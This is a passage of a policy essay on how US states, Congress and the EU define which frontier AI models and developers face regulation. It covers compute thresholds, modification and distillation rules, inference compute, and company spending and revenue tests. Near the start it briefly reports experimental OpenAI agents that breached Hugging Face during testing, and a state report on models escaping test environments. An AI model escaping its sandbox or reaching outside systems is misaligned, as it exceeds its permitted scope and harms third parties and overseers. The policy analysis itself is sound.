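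A lower compute threshold would not have changed Snow's answer. If companies must report an incident only when it injures someone or causes enormous damage, covering more models only adds companies that need not report the same kind of event. SB 1047 used the same 10^26 figure as SB 53, but Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable under EU law, though similar ones in future may not be.

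The public therefore learned about the attack from the two companies involved. OpenAI later let in researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, but the researchers agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards had worked. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, 2026). In November the state sued the company, alleging that poor safeguards and monitoring had let experimental agents reach outside systems (News Made Clear, *California sues OpenAI over AI test safety after Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

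Two days after that lawsuit became news, on 18 November, the Newsom administration published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The state's Government Operations Agency had written the report with advice from four outside experts, including the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office. The summary in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) connects the proposals to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The main recommendations in that summary are:

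- baseline safety standards set by the state, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment;
- wider incident reporting, and a power for the state to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency;
- a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own more capable successors.

A new compute threshold is not among them. The emphasis on incident reporting and testing fits what went wrong in July, when the state's law applied to large developers but did not require them to report a serious failure. The proposal to lower the threshold rests on a separate argument about which models and developers the law should cover.

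### The dispute over 10^25

That argument had already begun in Washington. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a federal AI safety law, citing the dangers of biological attacks, mass job losses and a loss of human control. The proposal under discussion set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. On 30 November David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this was about a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that smaller firms would face costs that the leading laboratories could easily absorb, giving the laboratories a competitive advantage.

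The reasoning about costs is sound, though limited. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford, and one of 10^27 costs about $1.4 billion. If compliance cost $1 million regardless of a company's size, it would add about 7 per cent to the cost of the smaller run and less than 0.1 per cent to that of the larger.

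It is less certain whether 10^25 is far below the frontier. Sacks's comparison and McCandlish's disclosure are hard to reconcile unless they concern different models or different ways of counting. If leading models need 10^27 FLOP, a threshold of 10^26 is already far below the frontier, and lowering it would mostly add companies that are well behind. If some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10^26, they exceeded 10^25 by less than a factor of ten, if at all, and better algorithms will shrink that gap. Developers could narrow the dispute considerably by publishing training totals calculated by a common method.

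How much the lower threshold would cost small firms also depends on the duties attached to it. California's AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, would lower the threshold and add duties above it. Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill on 7 December, with the state's Department of Justice as a sponsor. Mowshowitz's commentary on the bill's text, *RTFB* (2026), summarises it as a tougher SB 53 with resident evaluators, real enforcement and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

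Developers would have to assess and address severe threats before using a model internally or releasing it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). State-assigned evaluators would oversee large frontier developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. The bill would also change the incident rules that failed in July. Lost Coast Outpost reports that the bill would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, and require companies to disclose incidents like the attack on Hugging Face.

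Mowshowitz, who supports AB 1 but expects its technical problems to need fixing, argues that its meaningful restrictions fall only on the leading laboratories. Newsweek's account suggests the same, since it describes evaluators who would oversee "large" developers. If that is how the bill works, Sacks's objection is much weaker against AB 1, because a small firm that crossed 10^25 would have to count its compute and comply with the basic rules but would escape the more expensive duties. A companion bill, SB 27, does more to spare small firms by combining the 10^25 figure with a test of $1 billion in research spending, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27*.

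Wiener supports covering more companies, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with legislators on the November report's recommendations (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). The Legislature can take up AB 1 when it returns in January. If the bill passes, California's threshold would match the EU's, but the state would no longer share the definition that New York adopted only in March.

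### A capability definition kept by a federal body

In August 2026 the Center for Data Innovation proposed replacing the fixed compute threshold with a definition based on capabilities. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, to write the definition. CAISI would consult industry, choose the capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address, and revise the definition as the technology changed.

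A definition of this kind would handle McCandlish's example well. It would cover a model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws, whether its developer had used 10^25 or 10^27 operations to train it, and it would exclude a large model without dangerous abilities. A single federal definition could also keep state definitions from diverging.

Test results exist only once there is a model to test, so they come too late to trigger rules on how developers secure the tests themselves. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face did so during the kind of test that would establish whether they were dangerous enough to regulate. Rules on test security therefore need another trigger, and planned compute is an obvious candidate. The proposal also depends on CAISI having the staff to test models and the independence to resist companies that would prefer a narrow definition.

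A capability definition therefore fits best as the second stage in the kind of screening Heim and Koessler recommend. Compute would determine who must notify the government and secure its tests, and CAISI would define the abilities that trigger heavier duties.

Congress may instead keep the 10^26 threshold. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft, uses the same threshold as the three state laws. According to Newsweek, the draft would also override for three years any state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, which could block parts of AB 1. Its sponsors had not formally introduced it by early December. In November, one of them, Representative Lori Trahan, outlined a different bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Hashim and colleagues describe as setting a federal floor.

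## Capability added outside the counted training run

Compute thresholds work best when one developer trains one model from scratch. But a company can download a finished model and train it further, train a new model on an old one's answers (distillation), or enlarge an old model. Anyone who runs a model can also have it use more computation on each question. Legislators have written rules on further training, and New York adopted a rule on distillation and then dropped it. The main threshold laws do not count the computation used to answer questions.

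### The EU's one-third rule

A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one, but the AI Act does not specify when. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines borrow from EU product law, which may treat a product as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

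For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for a modifier is 10^25 FLOP. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed in the previous section, that much further training costs about $14 million.

Many developers do not publish their training compute. If a modifier does not know the original model's figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (a third of 10^25). For any other general-purpose model, it is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP (a third of 10^23), which costs roughly $46,000.

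The fallback is stricter than the ordinary rule for most large models. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the 3 × 10^25 FLOP model. If it knows the original model's training compute, the ordinary rule applies, and the company is well below the threshold for becoming a provider. If it does not know, its modification exceeds the fallback threshold and it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. The original developer could spare its customers this problem by disclosing the model's training compute.

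The Commission chose a share instead of a fixed amount so that the rule would treat small and large models alike. Under the standard formula, a modifier that leaves the number of parameters unchanged reaches a third of the original compute when it trains on a third as much data. For the imaginary model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the threshold is 5 trillion additional tokens.

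A company whose changes to a model pass the threshold has limited duties. It must document only those changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. The duties are broader if the original is a systemic-risk model, because the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The company must then notify the Commission and take on all the systemic-risk duties.

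The original developer gets no one-third allowance, because all its later training counts as part of the same model. The Commission reasons that techniques such as distillation and merging weights make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. The original developer must also keep its own risk assessment up to date, but it cannot reasonably foresee how someone else's large modification will change the risk. Sometimes it is unclear who modified the model, for example when a customer fine-tunes it through the developer's online service. The Commission suggests that the answer may depend on who controls the weights.

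This difference in treatment leaves a gap near the threshold. The imaginary model used 9 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training. If its developer adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the presumption of systemic risk applies. If another company downloads the weights and adds the same amount, it does not become a provider, because it stays below its own threshold of 3 × 10^24. Both models have had the same amount of training, but nobody has to notify the Commission about the other company's version. The guidelines also contain no rule for adding together small modifications by several companies.

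The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". That fits Heim and Koessler's estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training.

### Further training under American law

According to the text in ETO AGORA, California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made a company the developer of a new covered model if it fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Smaller modifications could have produced a "covered model derivative", and the original developer would have had to consider the risks of derivatives in its safety protocol and tests.

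A fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning becomes stricter as models grow. SB 1047's threshold was 30 per cent of the original compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations, close to the EU's third, but 3 per cent for one trained with 10^27. The clause also had a drafting problem: the definition of a fine-tuned derivative repeated the $10 million minimum and so, read literally, excluded cheaper fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with 1 per cent of 10^26 operations costs about $1.4 million at the assumed price, so the definition would have missed the typical case.

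New York's current definition has no separate threshold for modifiers. Like California's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts the computing power used in a developer's later changes to "a preceding foundation model". But a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. This seems to protect a small company that lightly modifies a huge open model. It may also exempt a company that adds 2 × 10^25 operations to someone else's 9 × 10^25 model, even though the result would be a frontier model.

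Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that retrain or materially modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them. The state's Department of Financial Services could settle the question, since the amended law gives it broad power to make rules.

Another approach is to ask how much further training makes a measurable difference. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, did this for fine-tuning, one of four techniques they examined that can raise capability without a matching rise in counted compute. They used a published scaling law in which a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises. Because measured error varies by about 1 per cent, they looked for an improvement of 2 per cent:

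0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

The result is 14.4 per cent more compute, which they rounded up to 15. They proposed that the United States count fine-tuning towards its threshold only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute, in one round or several. The proposal addressed President Biden's executive order, which left unclear whether fine-tuning counted. They thought it impractical to track every modification, because the Hugging Face platform already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. By the same formula, the EU's one-third threshold corresponds to an improvement of about 4 per cent.

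The method is suited to catching attempts to pass off retraining as fine-tuning. It is weaker for narrow skills, because the scaling law describes general prediction error and a developer can choose training data for a particular task. Pistillo and Villalobos compared three families of fine-tuned models with their originals and found that fine-tuning always took less than 10 per cent of the original compute. It could still raise test scores significantly, particularly on narrow tasks. They also cite a technique that drastically improved results with between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the original compute. A company that trained a model in one dangerous skill could therefore stay far below both the 15 per cent threshold and the EU's one-third threshold.

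### Distillation and other reuse

When a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model through distillation, the student's compute total leaves out most of the relevant computation, which went into the teacher.

New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, also treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Cooley reports that the March 2026 amendments removed that clause and that the Act will take effect on 1 January 2027.

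The clause based the duty on which model a new model was derived from instead of on its size, which was sensible because distillation makes size misleading. But the $5 million minimum excluded many small student models. For example, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which costs about $1 million at the assumed price.

The definition would also have caused disputes. It covered supervised learning that used a larger model or its outputs to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". A regulator would have had to decide how similar the two models were and show that the larger one was above the threshold. This would have been hardest when a foreign developer used the larger model's outputs without permission, as US agencies accused Chinese companies of doing in 2026.

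The EU's count also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model, though the European Commission's broad idea of a model may partly make up for this. A small version that a developer distils from its own systemic-risk model could arguably count as the same model and be subject to the same duties. That reading would not cover a student model trained by another company.

Pistillo and Villalobos group distillation with two methods from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a new model learns from trained ones but can surpass them. In reincarnation, a developer uses earlier agents to train a new one quickly. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing models can cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of up to about ten.

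The evidence for a tenfold saving is mixed, so ten times is better read as a high estimate than as a standard conversion rate. In one comparison, distilled language models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, or two and a half times less. Another project distilled a model from Llama 2 with 50 times less compute. A kickstarted agent matched one trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps. Reincarnation saved 10 to 15 times when the aim was to match the earlier agent, but only two to five times when the aim was to surpass it. In several other examples the student was smaller than the teacher, but it didn't necessarily use less compute, because a small model can train on more data.

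They offer two amendments. The first would bring a student model under the law whenever its teacher was above the threshold, even if the developer never released the teacher. New York's original clause came close to this. The second would lower the threshold for reused models tenfold, to 10^25 in the United States and 10^24 in the EU.

The rule based on the teacher is easier to defend. Chatbot output is now common on the public web, so many new models have probably learned something from older ones. If any such learning lowered the threshold, 10^25 could become the US threshold for nearly everyone. A teacher rule at least depends on a fact that a developer's training records can establish, provided the law defines how much reliance on the teacher counts.

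### Model expansion

A developer can also enlarge a trained model by adding new parameters and continuing to train it. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch, because some of its parameters already encode useful patterns.

Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at 20 to 76 per cent, depending on the method. The method that saved 76 per cent on an image-recognition model saved 39 per cent on one language model and 60 per cent on another. In a separate experiment, enlarged models reached the same performance with about half the usual compute, and training the small starting model took only 1 per cent of the total.

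They propose lowering the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^25 in the United States and 5 × 10^24 in the EU, which corresponds to a saving of about half. More cautious thresholds of 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 would allow for a saving of 76 per cent.

In some cases, the first stage and the expansion each stay below the threshold but together exceed it. A law can solve this by adding the stages, as the EU does when it counts the computation used to train the weights a developer starts from. In other cases, the count includes all the computation and is still below the threshold because the method is efficient.

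A special threshold for expansion is harder to justify in the second case. Better data and training algorithms also produce more capability per operation, so a law would need a separate lower threshold for each. Developers would then argue about which technique they had used and how much compute it had saved. Lowering the general threshold, or adding a test of capability, would cover all these improvements at once.

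### Why inference is the hardest gap

The same weights can perform very differently depending on how much computation they use. The imaginary model needs about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce one token:

- a 500-token answer takes 10^14 operations;
- an answer after 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes 10^16;
- a hundred attempts of that length, from which the user keeps the best, take 10^18.

The most expensive answer uses ten thousand times as much computation as the cheapest, with no further training.

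*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives a mathematical account of this effect. It reproduces an experimental pattern in which accuracy rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of inference compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of percentage points. If a model scored 40 per cent at 10^14 operations and gained ten points with each tenfold increase, it would score 80 per cent at 10^18. A regulator citing either score as the model's capability would also need to specify how much inference compute was used.

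Game-playing programs showed the same effect earlier. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero was much stronger at Go when it searched through possible moves than when it relied on its trained network alone, and it played better when given more time to search.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate how much training this extra work can replace. They start from a model whose developer has balanced its size against the amount of training data. In such models, parameters and data grow together, so training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. Compute per token grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so it grows roughly with the square root of training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP has a baseline of about 10^11 operations per token.

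Using 100 to 1,000 times the baseline inference compute can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. The benefit then usually levels off, except in mathematics and coding, where using 100,000 to a million times the baseline can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute.

One proposal is to convert inference above the baseline into an equivalent amount of training and add it to the count. If a model trained with 10^24 operations used 10^14 operations for inference instead of 10^11, the thousandfold increase would count as a hundredfold more training. Its adjusted total would be about 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold.

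| Technique | Estimated effect | Amendment proposed by Pistillo and Villalobos |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 15% more compute gives a measurable gain | Count it towards the US 10^26 threshold when it exceeds 15% of original compute |
| Reuse of models | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Cover students of covered teachers, or use 10^25 (US) and 10^24 (EU) |
| Model expansion | 20–76% less training compute | 5 × 10^25 (US) and 5 × 10^24 (EU), or 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 |
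| Heavy inference | About 100 times less training compute, and up to 10,000 times less in mathematics and coding | Add the training equivalent of the extra inference |

An identifiable developer carries out fine-tuning, distillation and expansion before the resulting model is used. Inference continues throughout the model's life, and the customer often chooses the amount. A conversion rule could therefore place the same model above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. A developer that has published the weights may never learn how anyone runs them.

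Current definitions avoid the problem by leaving inference out. The EU's count covers activities meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", and the state laws count training and modification.

Pistillo and Villalobos had two doubts about their own proposal. The first was that developers might not find heavy inference a worthwhile substitute for training, because it makes every request more expensive. That doubt has since weakened. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues noted in 2025 that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had adopted reasoning models, and that users often accepted slower answers in exchange for better ones. The second doubt, about how many models a regulator would have to watch, remains serious. If inference can replace 1,000 times as much training in coding, the regulator would have to watch models trained with as little as 10^22 FLOP, and there were already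 hundreds above 10^23.

### Which controls on inference are feasible

A regulator could instead place duties on the service that runs the model. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 possible measures, mainly from the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud services. Fifteen could build on systems a major provider was already running commercially. These included counting the tokens used for each request, recording reasoning tokens separately, identifying customers, limiting their rate of use, filtering outputs and suspending access.

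The other five were further from being ready. Ansari expected two within two or three years: records of which parts of a model handled a request, and secure hardware that can confirm which model produced an answer. Cryptographic proofs of a model's computation and hardware-backed certificates for each output still needed research. Regulatory measurement of each request's energy use was speculative.

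In these ratings, "deployable" means that the basic technology exists commercially, not that an outside regulator could rely on it. Thirteen of the 20 measures were adequate against a user with few resources, but only three were adequate against a user with the resources of a state. None was adequate against a state-level operator that ran the model itself, because most of the measures depend on the operator being honest. The ratings also concern commercial services, so they are little evidence that the measures would work for models on private hardware.

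The ratings depend partly on judgement. A second rater checked seven of the measures, agreed exactly on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. The finding that companies already count tokens is better supported, since they bill customers by the token.

A law could use token counts to require extra checks on customers who use very large amounts of inference. The counts would be less useful for recognising dangerous work by its volume alone. Ansari warns that improving efficiency will lower the amount of computation that a given capability needs, so a fixed inference threshold would become outdated, just as a training threshold would.

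### Counting everything

A simple response to all these gaps would be to count every operation that contributes to a model's capabilities. This mostly works for training by the developer, which has records of its own runs and can add fine-tuning, expansion and private data generation to the total.

A combined total works badly for inference. Suppose the imaginary model, trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, answers a billion short questions a day at 10^14 operations each. It uses 10^23 operations a day, so the combined total reaches 10^25 after ten days, although the weights haven't changed. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues observe that inference often substantially outweighs training for the leading language models, so a combined total would largely measure the number of customers.

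Counting the compute for each request avoids this, but there is no natural maximum to use in the calculation. A provider can cap requests on its own service, but a user can make many separate requests and choose among the answers. The conversion into training compute is also uncertain by a factor of ten. In Pistillo and Villalobos's general estimate, the same hundredfold saving in training compute may take either 100 or 1,000 times the baseline inference. By comparison, the European Commission allows developers a 30 per cent error when they estimate training compute.

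Counting the compute of a model's ancestors would create similar difficulties. If a student model's total included all its teacher's compute, a tiny model distilled from a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have a larger total than most leading models had a few years ago. The developer might not know the teacher's total, or even that a teacher was involved. Those who modify models under the EU rules often do not know the original model's total either. The European Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data because such data may be indistinguishable from other public material.

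A complete count would therefore be less informative and much harder to verify. A law would do better to count the training that a developer can document, treat as a separate question whether the developer deliberately trained on a covered model's outputs, and address inference through testing.

New York considered a provision of this last kind. An earlier draft of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, would have required developers to explain how their tests assessed whether a model could "be executed with increased computational resources" in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. The amended Act does not require safety frameworks to include this explanation. The draft requirement would have applied only to models that the law already covered, so it would not have reached a smaller model that someone ran with a large amount of compute.

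## Rules that depend on the size of the company

A law can avoid measuring models by attaching its duties to the company that develops them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed applying frontier AI rules to the few large businesses at the frontier, which it estimated at five to ten firms in the United States. Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House science office and, according to Ziosi, now works at OpenAI, which such a law would cover.

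### Why the model may be the wrong unit

Ball and Ramakrishnan first point out that a model is only part of what makes an AI system capable. Developers also connect several models to each other and other software, known as scaffolding, and decide how much computation to use on a task. A hundred small models working in parallel might be as dangerous as one large model, even if none comes near a compute threshold. OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months of o1's release. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought it unlikely that o3-mini had used 10^26 FLOP.

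Some risks come from a developer's conduct rather than a model's traits. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign state steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Risks can also come from a combination of models. If a company has a highly capable agent without dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it, tests of each model alone could miss what the two can do together.

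In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its hardware, its governance and the models it uses only internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan were among the paper's many contributors, so it is not fully independent support for their view.

Another argument for company-based rules is that facts about models go out of date faster than facts about companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that post-training once took about 1 per cent of a model's training compute, but that industry observers put it at 10 to 20 per cent by 2025. New methods also raise questions about what to count. If a covered model produces a more efficient design, should the law cover a smaller model built on that design? If a model keeps learning after release, when does its training end? Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier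 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had warned that continual learning could make the idea of a single, fixed model obsolete. The list of leading companies changes more slowly, and legislators without technical training can follow it more easily.

If new duties apply when tests find dangerous capabilities, rather than when a model passes a compute threshold, developers have a reason not to look for those capabilities. A company-based trigger reduces that incentive because a bad test result does not change whether the law applies, although it may still lead to extra work.

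American law already regulates some industries this way. Drug regulators mostly assess individual products, and what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory does not usually make that pill more dangerous. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its internal processes fail, so many financial rules apply to the institution. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of US banks with at least $250 billion in assets, which face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve.

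The comparison with banks works well for an AI service that a company runs and keeps changing. It works less well for open-weight models, because the developer cannot change copies that other people have already downloaded. A bank's assets are also a fairly direct measure of the damage its failure could do, while a company's research budget is a less direct measure of the danger of its models.

### A $1 billion trigger

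Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a law that would cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The research must involve training advanced models on large and varied data, with the express or foreseeable aim of giving them broad abilities comparable to a typical person's. The $1 billion figure, which California's SB 27 also uses, is only an illustration. A legislature could count spending on compute alone or combine several tests.

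A proposed California ballot measure would also set its scope by company. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), it would create a state commission with authority over "frontier AI companies", defined as those that do substantial AI research in California and meet certain measures of scale.

Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the covered companies would have to do. They favour some transparency requirements but say they may disagree with each other about the rest. A moderate law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for especially risky decisions. The strictest version they describe would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences, continuous inspections and security clearances for staff.

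If a disclosure rule requires developers to report each new model, someone has to decide when a modified model counts as new. SB 53 leaves much of that decision to large developers, whose safety frameworks must explain how they make it. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a company report at regular intervals on major new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any of its models. The company would also report any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious risk, whether or not it called the result a new model. Companies and regulators would no longer have to agree on what counts as a new model, but they would still have to agree on what counts as a large gain.

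### SB 53's revenue tier

California already uses company size, but only for companies that have crossed its compute threshold. According to the text in ETO AGORA, a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same controlling owner.

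Legislators first set the revenue threshold at $100 million in a July 2025 amendment, which the California Assembly said was meant to avoid overburdening smaller startups. They later raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. Legislators therefore used revenue to judge which companies could afford to comply, not which were dangerous.

| SB 53 provision | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
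|---|---|---|
| Publish basic information about new models | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns | No | Yes |
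| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The last row matters most for smaller developers. A smaller developer that fails to report a serious incident breaks the law, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. Even for them, the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

The safety framework must cover internal governance, the security of unreleased weights and the company's own use of its models. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) calls it "an enterprise-level governance document". SB 53 resembles a hybrid that Ball and Ramakrishnan discussed, in which a model triggers the law but the duties concern the company. They thought such a hybrid could be a sensible intermediate step, though it would keep some drawbacks of a model-based trigger. Most of SB 53's duties still refer to frontier models, so a dangerous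 combination of smaller models could fall outside them.

Two imaginary companies show where the tiers leave gaps. Alder is an established software company that has $20 billion in annual revenue and spends $3 billion a year on AI research. It has trained an excellent model efficiently, with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, that run cost about $83 million, less than 3 per cent of the research budget. Alder falls outside SB 53 because it has never trained a model with more compute than that.

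Birch is a new laboratory that has raised $4 billion from investors. It spends $1.5 billion a year on research but has only $40 million in revenue. Training its main model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP and cost about $278 million. Birch is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it is not required to have a safety framework or to tell the state about risks from using the model internally.

If Birch earned $700 million in 2027, the heavier duties would begin in 2028. They could begin sooner if a company with enough revenue took control of Birch. A rich investor without control would not change the start date. The statute does not define "control", so lawyers could argue about whether an investor with a large stake and several board seats has it.

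The $1 billion spending test would cover both companies. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP would bring Alder under the law but would not by itself make Birch a large developer.

### Small firms, open weights and accounting

Bommasani and colleagues advised against basing AI rules on general measures of company size. They pointed to the Chinese developer DeepSeek as evidence that small organisations can build influential and potentially risky models, and noted that even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI might look small by number of employees. A general size test could also cover a huge company in another industry that was only trying out AI.

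A test of AI research spending solves most of the second problem, because it ignores the rest of a company's business, but it misses a capable developer that spends little. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if highly dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They argue that the leading companies would still need their own rules, because the most advanced systems would bring their own risks. For everyone else, they write, "we do not have any very good answer". Strict limits on who may possess powerful models could threaten personal liberty, and they doubt that such limits would work without close international coordination. They are more confident about strengthening critical infrastructure against attack.

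California's November 2026 report recommended baseline standards that would apply to all AI companies, according to the Governor of California. Combining these standards with heavier duties for large developers would answer part of the objection about small firms, but small firms would then bear some of the cost that the revenue test was meant to spare them.

Open-weight models make it harder to decide which company is the developer. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) gives the example of Airbnb, which makes extensive use of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If SB 53 counts the compute used to train the original model, Airbnb could become a large frontier developer by fine-tuning a big enough version of Qwen for customer service. If it doesn't, companies such as Cursor and Harvey, which build AI products for programmers and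 lawyers, could adapt powerful open models and avoid the law.

Curl suggested counting all the compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business, which would exclude Airbnb and include Google. This is a sensible use of a company test, but it needs a definition of "substantial", and it would not cover a small group that downloads a dangerous model and modifies it cheaply.

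A company might also divide its research among several subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example through the common-control tests in banking law. They add that so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt to split one up would be obvious. This reply is persuasive for the leading laboratories, but a law should still state that related companies count as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording has no clause on affiliates. SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue together but not their training compute.

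What counts as AI spending is harder to settle. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that narrow rules, such as counting only complete training runs, would let developers leave out substantial parts of their work. It recommends counting all of a project's costs, except for existing open resources and work intended only to reduce risks to society.

Those principles concern the cost of a single project, but the same choices arise in a company's annual budget. Suppose a laboratory spends $650 million on training and experiments, $250 million on research staff and $200 million on safety testing. The total is $1.1 billion, above the spending threshold. Without the safety testing it is $900 million, and the law does not apply. The exception for safety spending avoids penalising safety work, but it also gives the laboratory a reason to label more of its research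 as safety. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise compute thresholds for this kind of definitional problem, but their own trigger has the same problem. It matters less for companies that spend several billion dollars a year.

### Spending, revenue and compute compared

Brundage and colleagues discuss thresholds in an appendix about which companies should be audited. They define frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. They acknowledge that a sudden change in the pace of progress could greatly alter how many systems this definition covers, and that it would miss a narrow system with one dangerous skill. They explain that regulations more often use compute, revenue and spending, partly because these measures are easier to administer and companies can better predict whether a rule will apply.

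They do not rank the three. Revenue is probably the easiest to verify, because companies already keep accounts for tax authorities and investors, and last year's figure is fixed. But revenue measures sales, so a laboratory that kept its best models for its own research could have very little of it, and outsiders would know less about those models than about a public product.

Research spending is a better measure of whether a company can build frontier models, and a developer that cuts it to avoid the law risks falling behind. The company knows its budget in advance. An official would find the figure harder to check, because it depends on which salaries, experiments and shared computers count as AI research. A fixed dollar threshold would also become outdated, as a fixed compute threshold does.

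Of compute, spending and revenue, only compute identifies a particular training run, so it suits duties that must begin before that run. Spending suits duties that concern the whole company, such as vetting staff and overseeing internal use. Revenue is most useful for deciding how much paperwork a company can afford.

SB 53's heavier duties apply only to companies above both the compute threshold and the revenue threshold, so a company can avoid them by staying below either one. If the law applied those duties to any company above either a compute threshold or a spending threshold, it would cover both Alder and Birch, but also more companies that pose little danger. Brundage and colleagues suggest that expert regulators could reduce such errors by granting quick exemptions, and they want any threshold to be easy to change.

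California's first formal review of its definitions is due by 1 January 2027. The state collected public comments until June 2026, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. SB 53 requires the department to consider whether companies can work out their status before training, whether outsiders can check it, and whether "large frontier developer" still describes "well-resourced" developers. Birch has billions of dollars but few customers, so it is well-resourced without being large under the current definition. The department therefore has good reason to recommend a spending test alongside the revenue test.

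## US export controls on AI chips

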